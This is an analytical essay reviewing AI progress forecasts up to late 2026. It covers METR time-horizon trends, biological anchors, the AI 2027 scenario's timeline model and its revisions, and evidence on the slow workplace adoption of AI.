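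As models improved, they ran out of tasks they couldn't do in METR's earlier set. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. METR then warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. The new set has much longer tasks, some open-ended, and the 27-hour figure applies to the tasks with checkable answers.

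METR now estimates that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 would imply one of about 34 minutes 20 months earlier, in March 2025. A starting horizon of an hour would imply a doubling time of about 4.2 months. METR's range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best public model in March 2025, was 32 to 106 minutes. That range includes both starting points, so the measurements are too imprecise to distinguish the two rates.

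The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain task times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But an error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

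A doubling of AI's time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. The best models moved through this range from 2023 and were past it by March 2025. This may explain part of the acceleration in those years, but it can't explain the fast growth since then.

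### From test tasks to real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares extrapolations from METR's data with data on how AI companies use their own models. He estimates that the time horizon on real research work, at 80% reliability, is about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The extrapolations imply horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

The gap is smaller at 50% reliability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026. That suggests a 50% horizon of a little under three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's figure. Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows the work, we would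 expect a gap of about this size.

The horizon on real work has also grown quickly. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of tasks that take two to four hours. By October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long, so the horizon more than doubled in seven months. Naam finds that the horizon at 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October. Both findings can be true if models are improving at hard tasks faster than they are eliminating mistakes on ordinary ones.

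### Counting the brain's computations

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, known as "biological anchors", estimated when a developer would be able to afford to train an AI model that could transform the economy. Cotra based her estimates of the computation required on biology. Her lowest reference point was the computation one person's brain performs by adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations, and her highest was the computation performed by all the brains in evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹. She then projected when training would become affordable from trends in spending, the price of computing, and better algorithms, which reduce the computation a result requires. Her median date was about 2050, which she revised to about 2040 in 2022.

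Cotra badly underestimated algorithmic progress. She assumed that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance would halve every two to three years. The only study then available, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, had found a halving every 16 months in image recognition. Later research by Epoch AI found a halving about every eight months in language models.

The rate at which algorithms improve can change a forecast by years. Suppose developers need a million times more effective computing, or about 20 doublings, and higher spending and cheaper chips together provide one doubling a year. If better algorithms halve the computing needed every two and a half years, they add 0.4 doublings a year, and the wait is 20/1.4, or about 14 years. If they halve it every eight months, they add 1.5 doublings a year, and the wait is 8 years.

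Scott Alexander argued on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was enough by itself to ruin her forecast, and that her other inputs were more or less correct. A reader replied that social pressure to give a reasonable-sounding date might have influenced the result, noting that Cotra's 2022 revision listed about five changes that brought the date forward, and none was simply faster algorithmic progress. Alexander answered that she had only one study of algorithmic progress to work from. That explains her estimate of it, but the five changes show that a reasonable modeller could have chosen other inputs and got an earlier date.

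Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Cotra, who now works at METR, said in November 2026 that some evidence, read naively, implied extreme superintelligence within a year.

Models of this kind may still be useful where there is no trend to extend. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation works best for tasks AI can already do a little, and fails for those it can't do at all. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do. It didn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions, so extrapolating from the table would not have predicted the AI of 2025.

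Erdil's alternative starts from the fact that developers already have enough computing power to match a human brain and its lifetime of learning, but lack a good enough algorithm. He supposes that the total computing needed to find one lies between what developers have already used, perhaps 10³⁰ operations, and an upper limit of 10⁴⁵ set by evolution, with each power of ten equally likely. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover 3 of the 15 powers of ten, giving a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to 10% because the model may be wrong, then says the true figure should be significantly higher. The calculation makes the assumptions easy to see, but the answer depends almost entirely on the range he chose.

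### The curve behind AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which followers of Popper dismissed as prophecy, combined a trend with a model of how AI would speed up its own development. In the scenario, AI takes over all coding in March 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year. The authors presented this as plausible, but their median dates were later.

One version of their timeline model began with a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability and a first doubling time of 4.5 months, and made each later doubling 10% shorter. The time needed for infinitely many doublings is then

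4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

Since the model starts in 2025, its horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2029. The 1960 population equation grows in the same way.

A computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym pointed out that this date doesn't depend on the starting horizon. A model with a horizon of only 15 billionths of a second would need 36 doublings to reach 15 minutes, which would take 44 months, and its horizon would become infinite a month later. The critic also objected that the 10% figure, on which the result depended heavily, had no range of uncertainty and little evidence behind it. The forecast gave this curve a weight of only about 40%, with similar weight on an ordinary exponential, but it also shortened both timelines by assuming that AI would speed up research along the way.

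Eli Lifland, a co-author, accepted some of the criticisms, dropped one argument for the curve and added uncertainty about the 10%, but he still disagreed about the method. The group replaced the model around the end of 2025 and later acknowledged an error in a graph it had shared. Its forecasts have since moved in both directions.

| Date of update | Progress compared with AI 2027 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
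|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | About 65% of its pace | AI does all coding in 2029 | Early 2030s |
| August 2026 | 70–90% of its pace | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | AI's effect on research five months ahead | AI does all AI research in 2027 | 2027 |

The November row concerns a harder milestone than the others, so the change is larger than the dates suggest.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly on judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he cut the time horizon he thought it required from three years to one. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

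By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead preferred another measure, the speedup engineers get from working with AI. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a simple version in which the speedup minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the speedup was 2, that the excess over one doubled every five months, and that full automation would correspond to a speedup of 20. Growing the excess from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. But an experiment by METR had found a speedup between 1.04 and 1.2, and a survey of Anthropic's staff had found 4. With the other numbers unchanged, starting from 1.2 gives May 2029 and starting from 4 gives September 2027.

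### AI 2027's milestones in late 2026

The large revision in November followed an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic by four METR researchers. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), they estimated that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3), and that AI probably caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this that AI had multiplied the pace of progress by about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

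Outsiders can't check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending explains much of the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected less, predicting a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

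The scenario included several figures for the end of 2026 that can be compared with events.

| Measure | AI 2027, end of 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate | $55 billion | $68 billion (Anthropic, third quarter times four) |
| AI's effect on the pace of research | Software research 1.9 times as fast | All progress about 1.7 times as fast at Anthropic |
| 80% time horizon | About three working weeks | Roughly 5 to 7 hours |

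The second row is closer to a success than it looks, because AI progress also depends on computing power. If software accounts for half of that progress, making software research 1.9 times as fast makes overall progress only 1.45 times as fast. The horizon in the last row is based on the assumption that the 80% figure is still a sixth to a quarter of METR's 27 hours for public models. Reaching three working weeks (120 hours) from there would take more than four doublings, or over a year at the current rate.

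On these figures, the scenario underestimated how quickly revenue and research would advance but far overestimated how quickly time horizons would grow. AI sped up research with a much shorter time horizon than the original model assumed. Lifland and his co-authors had already conceded in August that nobody knew what time horizon, if any, would correspond to full automation of coding.

Their grading of the 2025 predictions had been similarly mixed. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. In the scenario, the leading company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the authors estimated the real gap at two months or less. They reasonably moved their dates later in response to the slower pace, then had to reverse the change within a year.

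### Fast capability and slow adoption

In April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology". They expected AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguished inventing better AI methods from developing products that use them, and both from the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. They cited an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, although it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

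The figures for 2026 support forecasts of slow adoption. Gallup found in the third quarter that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to the Census Bureau. In McKinsey's survey, the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. Over roughly the same period, METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, grew about tenfold if it doubled every 3.6 months.

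Revenue fits this account less well. Anthropic earned $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, probably because a small group of people uses AI very heavily. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, and the top tenth used at least $23,000 worth. Surveys that count users don't measure how heavily each person uses AI, and revenue is a poor measure of how many workplaces have changed.

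Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because chance limits how well anyone can do. The prediction has held so far, since AI has matched the best human forecasters but not clearly surpassed them. However, AI closed that gap in 2025 and 2026, so it had more room to improve than a sceptic might have guessed.

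In 2024, Daron Acemoglu forecast that AI would add only about 0.7% to output over ten years. He estimated that AI could help with about 20% of work, measured by wages, and that automation would be worth the cost for 23% of that work, or 4.6% of all work. He put the savings on that 4.6% at about 15%, which gives the 0.7%. Erdil objects that the forecast covers what better versions of the AI of 2024 could do, and leaves out tasks that AI had yet to learn. The 20% estimate is the weakest part of the forecast, though nobody can score the forecast until the ten years are over.

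People who expected rapid progress have also misjudged the industry. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who extended trends in computing and algorithms to forecast human-level AI by 2027. He expected secret algorithms to give American companies a lasting lead, but the best open Chinese models in mid-2026 were three to six months behind. He could not predict from his trend lines how quickly rivals would catch up.

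### What the next years could decide

Since 2020, most AI abilities have arrived sooner than forecast, whereas the famous promises of earlier decades were too early. The surveys, the superforecasters, biological anchors and the seven-month trend all predicted progress too late. *AI 2027* is the main exception, since it predicted progress on tests and time horizons too early. Extending only the latest growth rate gave the most accurate result, but this method was tested while progress was accelerating, which favored it, and it would overshoot in a slowdown.

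In 2025 Kwa and colleagues at METR projected that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Getting there from 27 hours takes 2.6 more doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, AI would reach that horizon in about September 2027. Even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, it would do so by mid-2028, the early end of the projected range.

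The AI Futures Project's forecast has a closer deadline. All its forecasters now expect that by the end of 2027 a company will be able to replace all its human researchers with AI and be better off than with the best human team and no AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will also be able to automate all white-collar work by then. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of the research milestone below 50%. The project's forecasters assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so choices like Anthropic's training delay could make a missed forecast harder to interpret. They would need to decide in advance how large a slowdown would excuse a miss.

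A lot depends on whether AI gets better at work that a computer can't check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models on automatically verified answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If models are still this weak at such work in late 2027 while their time horizons on checkable tasks keep doubling, the time horizon will have been a poor guide to the automation of research. If they improve quickly, sceptics will have to rely more on the argument that adoption is slow.

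In 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected generative AI to assist 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. A much higher figure would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of slow change, while a figure still near 4% after several more years of rapid capability gains would strongly support it.
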